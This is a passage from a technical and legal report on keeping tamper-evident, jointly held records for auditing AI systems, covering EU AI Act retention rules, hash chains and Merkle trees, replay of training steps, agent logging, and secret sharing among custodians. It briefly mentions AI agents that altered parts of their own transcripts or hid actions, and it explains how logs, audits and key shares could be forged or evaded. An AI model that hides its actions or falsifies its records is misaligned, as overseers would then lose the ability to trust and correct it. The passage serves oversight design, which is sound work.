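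The logs of the tool's first weeks of use have much weaker protection. The company must keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose calls for it, so it may be free to delete January's logs in July. By September, the six-month minimum covers only logs from March onwards. An employer that used the tool may have its own logs, but it could have deleted January's on the same schedule. If the AI Office had ordered the company in June to retain its data, the January logs would still exist.

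If the company had released the same model only as a general chatbot, the high-risk rules would not apply. The Commission could obtain the company's account of the January tests and their results. It could also ask for the transcripts, but the company could already have deleted them without breaking any retention rule. Under SB 53, a developer large enough to be covered would still have the unredacted version of its published report, but it could also have deleted the transcripts. The White House accord guarantees nothing in this case, and the FRONTIER Act would apply only if Congress passed it.

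An auditor with no public mandate, such as a university researcher, a journalist's expert or an organisation like METR acting on its own, has no right to any of these records. The auditor can get access only if the company consents or the authorities appoint them.

Even complete logs might not be enough, because the auditor may want to know how the model would have answered a slightly different question. No article of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the tested model available. Ku and Siddiqui report that, for 22 models retired by three companies, the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months and the shortest was about four. Retirement usually ends customers' access to a model without destroying it, so an authority could still ask for access.

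Groq, a company that hosts AI models, recommended that users of Llama 3.3 70B move to GPT-OSS 120B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two on 50 cases in which a model had to approve or decline a request, and the newer model reversed 19 of the older model's decisions. Different settings may account for some of the reversals, but an auditor could not assume that a rerun on the newer model would repeat the January result.

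### Whether the law requires or forbids shared custody

The EU's rule on representatives comes closest to requiring a second custodian. OpenAI and Anthropic, as American companies, must each appoint a representative in the EU, and the representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. If the company lost its copy, the authorities could ask the representative for theirs. The representative must also end the arrangement and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the company is breaking the AI Act.

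The company chooses the representative, though, and decides what goes into the documentation, so the representative is not an independent custodian. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act defines a representative as a person or organisation in the EU that has accepted a written mandate, so a company could appoint its own subsidiary. The representative also holds a readable copy of the documentation, which it could leak on its own, and it doesn't have to store logs. A European developer needs no representative, so its documentation may exist in only one place.

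The Act provides for the possibility that a company may not survive for ten years. Article 18(2) requires each member state to decide how the documentation for high-risk systems will remain available if the provider or its representative goes bankrupt or closes. A member state could use outside custodians for this, but the arrangement would cover only the documentation, since Article 18(2) does not mention automatic logs.

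No general rule in the Act forbids shared custody. Article 18 requires the provider to keep documentation "at the disposal" of the authorities but doesn't prescribe where. The wording on logs may leave a loophole, because providers must keep and hand them over only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a company gave its only copy to seven custodians and could no longer open it alone, it might argue that the logs were outside its control. The company should therefore keep a working copy, so that it remains answerable to the authorities while the custodians hold theirs.

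Article 4a of the Act lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as information about ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in their systems. They must not transmit that data to other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules come close to banning developers from depositing the data with custodians. Sending a custodian one encrypted piece would still transmit the data, even if the custodian could not read it. It is safer to deposit only a record of the bias test and its result.

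Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. If a checkpoint is split among seven organisations, each piece would probably need the same level of protection, since any four custodians could together rebuild the model.

Shared custody could also become legally binding without a new statute. Under Article 75b, a developer that the AI Office is already investigating can offer commitments to bring itself into compliance, and the AI Office can make them binding. The developer could offer to deposit future logs with outside custodians. If the AI Office made that commitment binding and the developer later stopped making deposits, the developer would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The offer would have to come from the developer. The Act lets the AI Office order a developer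 to retain its records, but does not expressly let it order the developer to give copies to anyone else.

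## Fixing a record when it is made

The EU's AI Act makes some developers keep logs, but a developer can comply with a file that it is free to edit. To show that a record wasn't edited later, the developer has to give outsiders a commitment soon after making the record. A training run or a busy agent produces thousands of records, so lodging a commitment for each one would be impractical. Hash chains and Merkle trees reduce a long series of records to one short value, which outside witnesses can sign.

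### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose a developer has tested a model four times and saved the transcripts A, B, C and D. To build a hash chain, the developer's software takes a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros, joins it to A and hashes the pair. It joins that hash to B and hashes again, then does the same with C and D. The last hash, called the tip, depends on all four transcripts and on their order. If someone later changes a word in B, the hash at B changes, and so does every hash after it.

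*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different series of records cannot end in the same tip unless someone has broken the hash function. For series of equal length, the proof works backwards from the shared tip. At the last step where the two chains had different inputs, those inputs must have produced the same hash, which a good hash function makes practically impossible. An auditor who holds the tip can therefore check the whole log by recalculating the chain.

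To confirm this way that transcript B belongs to the chain, the auditor also needs C and D, and in a log of a million records the auditor could need nearly all of them. A Merkle tree shortens the check by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains at the top. In this drawing, H is the hash function and + joins two values end to end.

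```
                root = H(ab + cd)
               /                 \
        ab = H(a + b)       cd = H(c + d)
         /       \           /       \
    a = H(A)  b = H(B)  c = H(C)  d = H(D)
        |         |         |         |
        A         B         C         D
```

An auditor who has the root and wants to check transcript C needs only two more values, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, joins c to d and hashes the result to get cd, then joins ab to cd and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, C is in the tree unaltered. The auditor has not seen A, B or D. The values d and ab are called an inclusion proof. The proof grows slowly with the log, and for a million records it contains 20 hashes.

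### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A developer that keeps the only copy of the log can rewrite it and sign a new root, just as it could rewrite a single file. It can also show one version to a regulator and another to a customer's auditor, which cryptographers call equivocation, or forking the log. Each version will be internally consistent, so the regulator and the auditor won't notice unless they compare roots.

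*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records the decisions of an AI system's policy filter in a chained series of signed Merkle trees. The prototype can build and sign a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. But the paper acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can still fork the history, or drop records that have not yet gone into a tree, unless the recipients compare roots or an outside witness keeps copies of them.

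A witness receives each root when the developer publishes it, checks it against the previous one, signs it and keeps a copy. If the developer adds four more transcripts, E to H, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of the four new transcripts. The developer sends the witness that combined hash, and the witness uses it and the old root to recalculate the new one. If the developer had meanwhile altered B, the recalculated root would not match the published one. Checking logs of other sizes takes a few more hashes, but the witness never has to see a transcript.

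A single witness might collude with the developer or have its signing key stolen. Suppose the seven custodians from the earlier example also act as witnesses, and auditors accept only roots with at least five signatures. Any two accepted roots then share at least three signers (5 + 5 − 7 = 3), so the developer could show two auditors different logs only if at least three witnesses had signed both roots. If auditors required only four signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. But requiring five lets three absent witnesses delay every new root.

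Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the web. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate, and an authority that issues one to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as the site. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs. Beshane notes that these logs use Merkle trees, signed roots and checks that each new root is consistent with the last. Different organisations operate the logs, and Google's Chrome browser expects a certificate to carry signed promises to log it from at least two of them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. To hide a false certificate from the owner, an attacker would need both operators that signed those promises to cooperate.

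AI developers could send their roots to several logs in the same way, but they would have less reason to log everything. Browsers reject a certificate that no log has accepted, whereas a model works equally well if its developer never logged a failed test. A regulator or a large customer would have to enforce logging instead, for example by refusing any test result whose commitment is missing or dated after the model's release.

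Witnesses also can't protect a record before its root reaches them, and a crash before then can destroy it. Beshane measured how much a system slows down when it saves each record safely to disk before answering a request. On an Apple M4 Pro, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 240 when it waited. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Few users would notice 16 milliseconds, but a popular service would probably need many such logs running in parallel.

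### Replaying parts of a training run

An auditor can also test whether the records of a training run are true. If the developer commits to the state of the model at each step, the auditor can repeat some of the steps and compare the results.

Hengrui Jia and six colleagues proposed a version of this, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data that led from each to the next, and a verifier recalculates selected stretches of the training. They argued that forging such a record would take as much work as training the model honestly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues disproved this the same year in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. A forger can choose the intermediate models first and then adjust the data until a training step seems to lead from one to the next. This technique, which attackers also use to adjust an image until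 a classifier mislabels it, takes much less work than training.

All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which identified further weaknesses in it. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as a problem for future research.

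*ReplayAudit* sets itself a narrower task, which is to check whether a contractor fine-tuned a client's model as agreed. It has five stages.

1. Before training, the client and the contractor fix the base model, the settings, the dataset and the rule for choosing which steps to check. They publish hashes of these.
2. During training, the contractor commits to every step. The commitment covers the state before and after, the batch of data, the reported loss and the previous commitment. At regular intervals, every five steps in the main tests, the contractor also saves a complete checkpoint.
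3. After the last step, the contractor seals the run by handing over the tip of the chain, the Merkle root of all the commitments and the hash of the final weights.
4. Only then does the auditor learn which steps a random draw has selected. A contractor that knew them in advance could perform those steps properly and cheat on the rest.
5. For each selected step, the contractor supplies the preceding checkpoint and the data. The auditor reruns the training from the checkpoint to that step and compares every result with the sealed record.

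The last stage requires more than the saved weights. AdamW, the training algorithm used here, adjusts each weight using running averages of its past gradients (which measure how the weight affects the error) and of their squares. An auditor who restarted with the right weights but empty averages would get a different next step, so the checkpoint must include the averages. It must also include the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and in the dataset, and the state of the random number generator.

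These complete checkpoints were small because the contractor used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Each took about 61 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. If the contractor had trained all 7 billion, a checkpoint would take about 84 gigabytes, assuming four bytes for each weight and for each of its two averages. Saving one every five steps would soon become expensive.

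Replay also depends on repeating the arithmetic exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *ReplayAudit* accepts only an exact match, because a cheating contractor could use any tolerance to make small changes that add up. It exactly matched all 2,100 steps it replayed, on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The auditor needed the same type of processor and the same software as the contractor. The method slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts, mostly because the processors had to work in a fixed order. Hashing and committing added less than 1%.

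### How likely a random check is to find a bad step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them would fail the check, and the auditor draws s steps at random. The probability of drawing at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of N. The fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every bad step. For a run of 200 steps from which the auditor draws 10, *ReplayAudit* gives these values:

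| Bad steps | Probability of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% |
| 5 | 22.83% |
| 10 | 40.85% |

A contractor who tampers with one step will therefore usually go undetected. The auditor would have to draw 180 of the 200 steps to have a 90% chance of including that one. The auditor's actual odds are somewhat better, because the auditor also replays the steps between the checkpoint and the selected step. In one calculation with five skipped updates, this raised the chance of covering a bad step from about 23% to 55%.

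*ReplayAudit* ranks steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight changes are, then draws about 80% of the sample from the top 15% to improve the odds of finding a bad step. The researchers compared this with purely random sampling on a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, making both samples large enough for a 90% chance of including a bad step. When the contractor had used four times the agreed learning rate at five steps, guided sampling needed 12 draws instead of 37, and the median audit took 49% less time. With ten such steps, it needed 6 draws instead of 20, and the median audit took 67% less time.

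When the contractor had skipped five weight updates, the ranking placed none of them among the most suspicious steps. The guided method therefore needed 46 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer.

These savings are less useful than they look. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know, and they measured all the times on a single honest run. The contractor also writes the figures that determine the ranking. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers replaced the figures for the bad steps with ordinary ones, and the guided method then needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for random sampling. An auditor who distrusts the developer would do better to draw at random.

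The researchers also ran a complete audit on a 7-billion-parameter model. They planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false loss, a false report of the size of a weight change, and a skipped update. The random draw selected ten steps. The first seven passed. The eighth exposed the false report, because the contractor had recorded a weight change of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds.

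This prototype left out three safeguards in the full design. It drew the steps with a local random number generator instead of a public randomness service, and no independent party attested to when the contractor sealed the run. Without these two safeguards, a contractor might prepare several sealed versions and submit one whose drawn steps pass the checks. The prototype checked the hash of each batch but not whether the batch came from the agreed dataset. That check matters because attackers have forged proof-of-learning by adjusting the data.

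*OPEN-1B* (2026) applies exact replay to the full training of a small language model, not just fine-tuning. Its developers published a hash for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the complete data and code. Anyone can rerun any step, even on a laptop processor, because the developers designed the arithmetic to give identical results on different hardware. This design made the central calculations several times slower. Partly for that reason, they trained the model on roughly a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower on benchmarks. Frontier developers would be unlikely to accept such a slowdown, and none of these experiments comes close to their scale.

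### Recording what agents do

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies hash chains and Merkle trees to AI agents. Its prototype intercepts each tool call and records the action the model proposed, the safety rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources and software versions involved, and which other agent, if any, delegated the task.

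It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, because reasoning text varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. This omission is serious for an investigator. METR's team at OpenAI had to establish how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions, and these records would have been little help with the first question.

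The recorder chains the events, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain, which serves as the witness. The researchers tested it mainly on synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. It took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. On 38 real events from a coding agent, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per event. These delays are negligible compared with the time a typical tool call takes.

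The researchers then tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The table gives the share of attempts that each version of the recorder detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
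| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. The last row, on forks, matters most for audits. The edits in this test left the later hashes untouched, but an operator who rewrites its own log can recalculate them, which creates a fork. Only the version with an outside witness detected forks. There were no false alarms, but each figure comes from a single run with ten attempts, so the test confirms that the design works as intended and gives little evidence of how it would fare against a skilled attacker.

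For 100,000 events, the researchers estimate that publishing the roots would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing more often costs more but leaves less time for tampering. At one event a second, the newest records are exposed to tampering for up to 100 seconds if each tree holds 100 events, or up to about 17 minutes if it holds 1,000.

An audit regime may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves see a blockchain as useful mainly in disputes between parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. If a developer and its auditors have already appointed custodians, those custodians can witness the roots more simply and probably more cheaply.

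The blockchain stores only the roots, while the operator keeps the events and the master key that opens them. An auditor investigating three events can receive keys for just those three, but only if the operator cooperates and still has the events.

### Grading the evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades a record by who could have altered it without detection. In its scheme, the operator runs the agent and the provider supplies it.

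| Grade | Typical record | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Changes by the agent, the operator or the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records whose roots outsiders have witnessed | Fabrication before the provider commits to the record |
| 3 | Records made inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor | A compromise of that environment |

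An audit's grade for records is that of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. The transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators would get a 1 at best, since OpenAI controlled them and agents had altered parts of some. The same transcripts could have reached grade 2 with witnessed roots. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator's own auditor would therefore score 0 if it relied on the agent's account.

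A record can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses with software that stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes. At 74 addresses it received exactly that many bytes, so it had probably saved only the beginning of the content. If the company had hashed, signed and witnessed these fragments correctly, each would have earned a high grade.

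They therefore want every important record to carry a separate declaration of scope, which states whether the observation finished, which population the record comes from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. If a record lacks this declaration, an auditor may not use it to draw conclusions about anything beyond its contents. A declaration would have helped the investigators who had to ask OpenAI how it had selected the 285 transcripts it first supplied. A declaration can be false, but a developer that signs one has made a specific claim that an auditor can later test.

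### False entries and missing ones

A commitment fixes whatever the developer submits, including a false entry. An auditor can check the entry for a training step by repeating the calculation, but can't repeat an email that an agent sent, so the auditor has to compare the agent's log with someone else's.

Missing entries are harder to find. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signing and chaining entries cannot reveal them. For example, an agent might send three emails but log only the two that a person approved. The log would be the same as if the agent had sent only those two, with the same valid signatures and the same root for a witness to sign. An auditor who reads only that log cannot tell whether a person approved every email.

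Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and passes verification, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email existed, but not who sent it. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. One well-documented violation disproves a claim that a person approves every email, but to confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record that would contain any email the agent left out.

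The experiment by Dai and colleagues supports this argument. Zhao reports that a log kept outside the coding tool exposed all 28 planted faults that the tool's own hash chain had missed.

The second record is useful only if the developer does not control it. A tool provider's log can meet that condition, but a test that a developer runs entirely on its own computers may leave no record anywhere else. If the developer rents computers instead, the cloud company's usage records can at least show that a large job ran on a day when the developer's log has no entry.

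## Storing the records with several custodians and splitting the key

Witnesses that keep only hashes can't restore a deleted record, so custodians have to store the record itself. To save space, each stores only a fraction of the encrypted file. Only the key, typically 32 bytes long, is split by secret sharing, which takes more space for the same amount of data.

### Dividing the encrypted file

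An erasure code turns a file into n pieces so that any k of them can restore it. Suppose the file consists of three numbers, 13, 10 and 2, and there are five custodians. The software treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x², and gives each custodian its value at a different x. It works modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

| Custodian | Value of f | Piece (remainder) |
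|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 10 + 2 = 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 + 20 + 8 = 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 + 30 + 18 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 + 40 + 32 = 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 + 50 + 50 = 113 | 11 |

Just as two points determine a straight line, three points determine a polynomial of this kind, so any three custodians can recover all three numbers. The five pieces together take up five thirds as much space as the original. For a large file, the software repeats the calculation for each small block.

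These pieces don't keep the file's contents secret, because anyone who has two of them and correctly guesses one of the original numbers can calculate the other two numbers. The developer must therefore encrypt the file before dividing it, and then protect the key.

*Secret Sharing Made Short*, a 1993 paper by Hugo Krawczyk of IBM, combined the necessary steps. If any t of the n custodians together can recover the records, his method works as follows.

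1. The developer chooses a random key and encrypts the record with it.
2. An erasure code turns the encrypted record into n pieces, any t of which restore it.
3. A secret-sharing scheme splits the key into n shares, any t of which restore it.
4. Each custodian receives one piece and, over a private channel, one share.

The developer could instead apply secret sharing to the whole record. That would keep it secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but each share would have to be at least as long as the record. Krawczyk compares the two methods for a database on five servers, any three of which can restore it. Sharing the whole database takes 400% more space than a single copy, while his method takes 66% more. The secrecy of his method depends on the encryption. He proved that anyone who could learn something about the record from fewer than t shares could also break the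 encryption. This dependence is reasonable, since developers already rely on encryption to protect their other files.

In the four-of-seven example, a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of records becomes seven pieces of 250 terabytes each. Together they occupy 1.75 petabytes, compared with seven petabytes for seven full copies. A higher threshold makes the pieces smaller, so the total falls to 1.4 petabytes at five of seven. These totals exclude the developer's own working copy.

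A custodian might return a damaged piece or alter one on purpose. A single bad piece spoils the rebuilt file, and there are 35 ways to choose four pieces out of seven, so an auditor could take a long time to find a good combination. In Krawczyk's remedy, the developer signs every piece and every share before sending them out, so that the auditor can discard any that fail the check. Lodging a hash of each piece with a witness would serve the same purpose. The seven-custodian arrangement then withstands up to three dishonest custodians.

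### Which records are small enough to disperse

Test transcripts take up little space. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per token, so each of the seven custodians would store about 2.5 gigabytes. Even if the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators averaged ten million tokens each, they would total about 52 gigabytes.

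Checkpoints are far larger. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, puts a full checkpoint at 912 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, 5.29 terabytes for 405 billion, and 15 terabytes for a trillion. Other figures for a trillion parameters are similar. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, counts 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes, while MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 18 terabytes. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports a test simulating a model with 1.25 trillion parameters, in which the storage system wrote 877.52 gibibytes a second for 17.74 seconds, or about 16.7 terabytes.

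In the trillion-parameter checkpoint, 13.2 of the 15 terabytes hold the state of the training algorithm, which an auditor needs to replay the training but not to test the model. The weights take up about two terabytes.

The number of checkpoints affects the cost even more than their size. Lockwood (2025), in *LLM training in practice*, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs, about 2,100 per job on average. Some runs may save many more. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 processors should save a checkpoint every minute and a half because its hardware fails so often. For a trillion-parameter model, that would produce over 14 petabytes a day.

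The table shows what seven custodians would have to store if any four pieces are enough to recover the records. The costs assume an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| Records | Original size | Dispersed size | Per custodian | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of 21,730 agent runs | 10 GB | 17.5 GB | 2.5 GB | $4 |
| One checkpoint, 70 billion parameters | 912 GB | 1.6 TB | 228 GB | $380 |
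| One checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters | 15 TB | 26 TB | 3.75 TB | $6,300 |
| 21 such checkpoints | 315 TB | 551 TB | 79 TB | $132,000 |
| 2,100 such checkpoints | 31.5 PB | 55 PB | 7.9 PB | $13 million |

A frontier developer can easily afford to disperse every test transcript, settings file and change log, along with the weights of every version it tests or releases. Dispersing every checkpoint would be expensive and mostly pointless, since developers save most of them only to recover from crashes. A better plan is to give a witness the hash of every checkpoint, then disperse one checkpoint in a hundred, chosen at random after the witness has the hashes. An auditor could later replay the training from a preserved checkpoint to the next checkpoint and compare the result with that checkpoint's hash, although nobody has demonstrated exact replay at this scale.

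Sending 26 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes nearly six hours, so the developer should lodge the hash immediately and send the pieces afterwards. That way, it can't alter the checkpoint undetected during the transfer.

### Splitting the key with Shamir's scheme

A safe that any four of seven people could open, but no three could, would need 35 ordinary padlocks, and each person would have to carry 20 keys. Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that requires only one number per person. It uses the same kind of polynomial as the erasure code, but only the first coefficient carries information and the others are random.

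Suppose that the key is 13 and that any three of five custodians should be able to restore it. The dealer, which is whoever splits the key, picks two random numbers between 0 and 16. If they happen to be 10 and 2, the polynomial is again f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x², and the shares are again 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11. The key is the value of the polynomial at x = 0. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it from their shares:

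f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 24 − 21 + 10 = 13

Other groups of custodians use different multipliers. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10·f(3) − 15·f(4) + 6·f(5) = 100 − 0 + 66 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17.

Custodians 1 and 2 learn nothing about the key from their two shares. When they put 8 and 7 into the formula, they get a key equal to 3 plus custodian 3's share, modulo 17. If that share is 0, the key is 3, and if it is 1, the key is 4. Each of the 17 possible shares gives a different key, and all 17 keys are equally likely because the dealer chose the other coefficients at random.

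This works only because the dealer uses remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, custodians 1 and 2 would hold 25 and 41. With a and b as the random coefficients, key + a + b = 25 and key + 2a + 4b = 41, so key = 9 + 2b. Since b is a whole number, the key must be odd, and the two custodians could rule out half of the possibilities.

Real systems use 256-bit keys and a prime number larger than any such key, so guessing the key is infeasible. If recovering the key requires four of seven shares, the polynomial also needs an x³ term. Seven shares of a 32-byte key total about 224 bytes, negligible next to even a short transcript.

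### When the developer deals bad shares

Shamir's scheme relies on the dealer, who splits the key, to be honest. A developer that splits its own keys might deal bad shares so that it appears to deposit its records while making sure that nobody can open them. Suppose it gives custodian 3 the number 5 instead of 10. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would then calculate 24 − 21 + 5 = 8, which is the wrong key, while custodians 1, 2 and 4 would still get the right one, 13. An auditor working with the first group couldn't open the file, and couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt a bad share or custodian 3 had altered a good one.

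Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check its share on arrival. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the developer disguises each coefficient by raising an agreed number to the power of that coefficient and taking the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime. The developer then publishes the results. They are easy to calculate, but if the prime is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover the coefficients from them.

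The check can be done by hand with small numbers. Let the agreed number be 8 and the prime 103, for which the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps. For the coefficients 13, 10 and 2, the developer publishes 30, 93 and 64, the remainders when 8¹³, 8¹⁰ and 8² are divided by 103. Custodian 1's share is the sum of the coefficients, 25, reduced to 8 by subtracting 17. Adding exponents is the same as multiplying powers, so the product of the published numbers should have the same remainder as 8 raised to the power of the share. Both 30 × 93 × 64 and 8⁸ leave 61. If the developer had given custodian 1 a share of 9 instead, 8⁹ would have left 76, and the custodian would have known that the share was wrong.

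The other custodians do a similar calculation, in which custodian x raises the second published number to the power x and the third to the power x² before multiplying. A custodian whose check fails complains publicly, and the developer must then publish the disputed share for everyone to check. The custodians reject the deposit if too many of them complain.

Feldman's method is risky for long-lived records because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the key from the published numbers, even years later. Newer versions use hashes instead, which should withstand such a computer.

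### Creating a key that nobody holds

Custodians can also create the key themselves, which stops the developer from dealing bad shares. In distributed key generation, each custodian chooses a random secret number and deals verifiable shares of it to all the others. Each custodian then adds up the shares it has received to get its share of the committee's private key, which is the total of all the secret numbers. No one calculates that total, and with a threshold of four, three custodians can't work it out together. The custodians can use the disguised numbers they published during this process to calculate a matching public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt.

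The developer still encrypts each record with a fresh random key, then encrypts that key with the committee's public key and deposits the encrypted key alongside the pieces of the file. Each custodian needs to protect only one share of the committee's key, however many records the developer deposits.

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) applies this approach to cryptocurrency. Several regulators generate a joint key, and users encrypt their transaction details with the public half. The regulators can read a transaction only if enough of them cooperate.

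A long-lived key is risky, though, because anyone who obtains it can open every record encrypted with it, past or future. Krawczyk raised this objection to giving escrow agencies, which hold keys on other people's behalf, shares of a user's permanent key. He preferred to share each message separately, which his short shares made practical. A committee can also reduce the risk by using its shares to unlock one record key at a time, without ever reassembling its own private key.

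*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI prototype from the company Eigen Labs that checks whether an operator ran a language model honestly. The operator encrypts each request and answer and publishes them to a separate storage network. If someone disputes an answer, a group of verifiers rebuilds the private key from its shares inside trusted execution environments, decrypts the log, reruns the model and compares the outputs byte by byte. The holders of the key shares release them only to an environment that proves it is running the approved program. But the same key is used for the whole application, so a flaw in a single environment could expose every log encrypted with it. The system also allows disputes only for a fixed period after each answer, whereas an auditor might need a record years later.

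Other designs give each part of a record its own key. *TRUST* (2026), a proposed framework in which many auditors check an AI system's reasoning, encrypts each step separately. An auditor receives keys only for the steps it has to check and those immediately before them, so no auditor can reconstruct the whole chain. The agent recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues derives each event's key from a key for a group of events, so an auditor who obtains the group's key, for instance through a subpoena, can open every event in the group. Custodians who want to release only some of a group's events should therefore never release the group's key.

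### Renewing the shares

An attacker who breaks into a different custodian every two and a half years would collect four shares over the AI Act's ten-year retention period, enough to decrypt all the records. Proactive secret sharing prevents this by periodically replacing all the shares without changing the key.

To do this, the custodians add a new random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero. In the example with five custodians, they might add 4x + 5x², again modulo 17.

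| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 3 |

The new shares of custodians 1, 2 and 3 give the same key as before, since 0 − 3 + 16 = 13. A thief with the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 and the new share of custodian 3 would calculate 24 − 21 + 16 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2 rather than the key, 13. The thief must therefore steal enough shares between one renewal and the next.

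The custodians create the polynomial together by each contributing a random polynomial and adding them all up. No single custodian should choose it, because anyone who knows it can convert old shares into new ones.

Renewing the shares of a key takes little work because the encrypted files stay where they are. *PROPYLA* (2017), a design for long-term storage, splits and renews the data itself. This guards against someone eventually breaking the encryption, which renewing a key can't do. However, perfect secrecy requires each share to be as long as the data, so seven custodians holding a petabyte of records would have to rewrite seven petabytes at every renewal, which would be excessive for most audit records.

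Renewal protects the key only if the custodians destroy their old shares, including any in backups. Renewal doesn't change the key, so any four old shares from the same period can still reconstruct it. Suppose a thief stole three shares in 2028, shortly before a renewal. The thief could still complete the set with an old share from another custodian's backup tape, but never if the other four custodians had erased all their copies. The custodians can check one another's new shares mathematically, but they cannot prove that they deleted the old ones.

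### Replacing a custodian

Over ten years, some custodians are likely to close, merge or resign. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains why it is unsafe for a departing custodian to hand its share directly to its successor. For example, if any three of five custodians can use the key, an attacker who can control only two at a time could still obtain it. The attacker first controls custodians 1 and 2 and learns their shares. Custodians 2 and 3 then leave and pass on their shares, and the attacker takes control of their successors instead. It now has shares 1, 2 and 3, which are enough to use the key.

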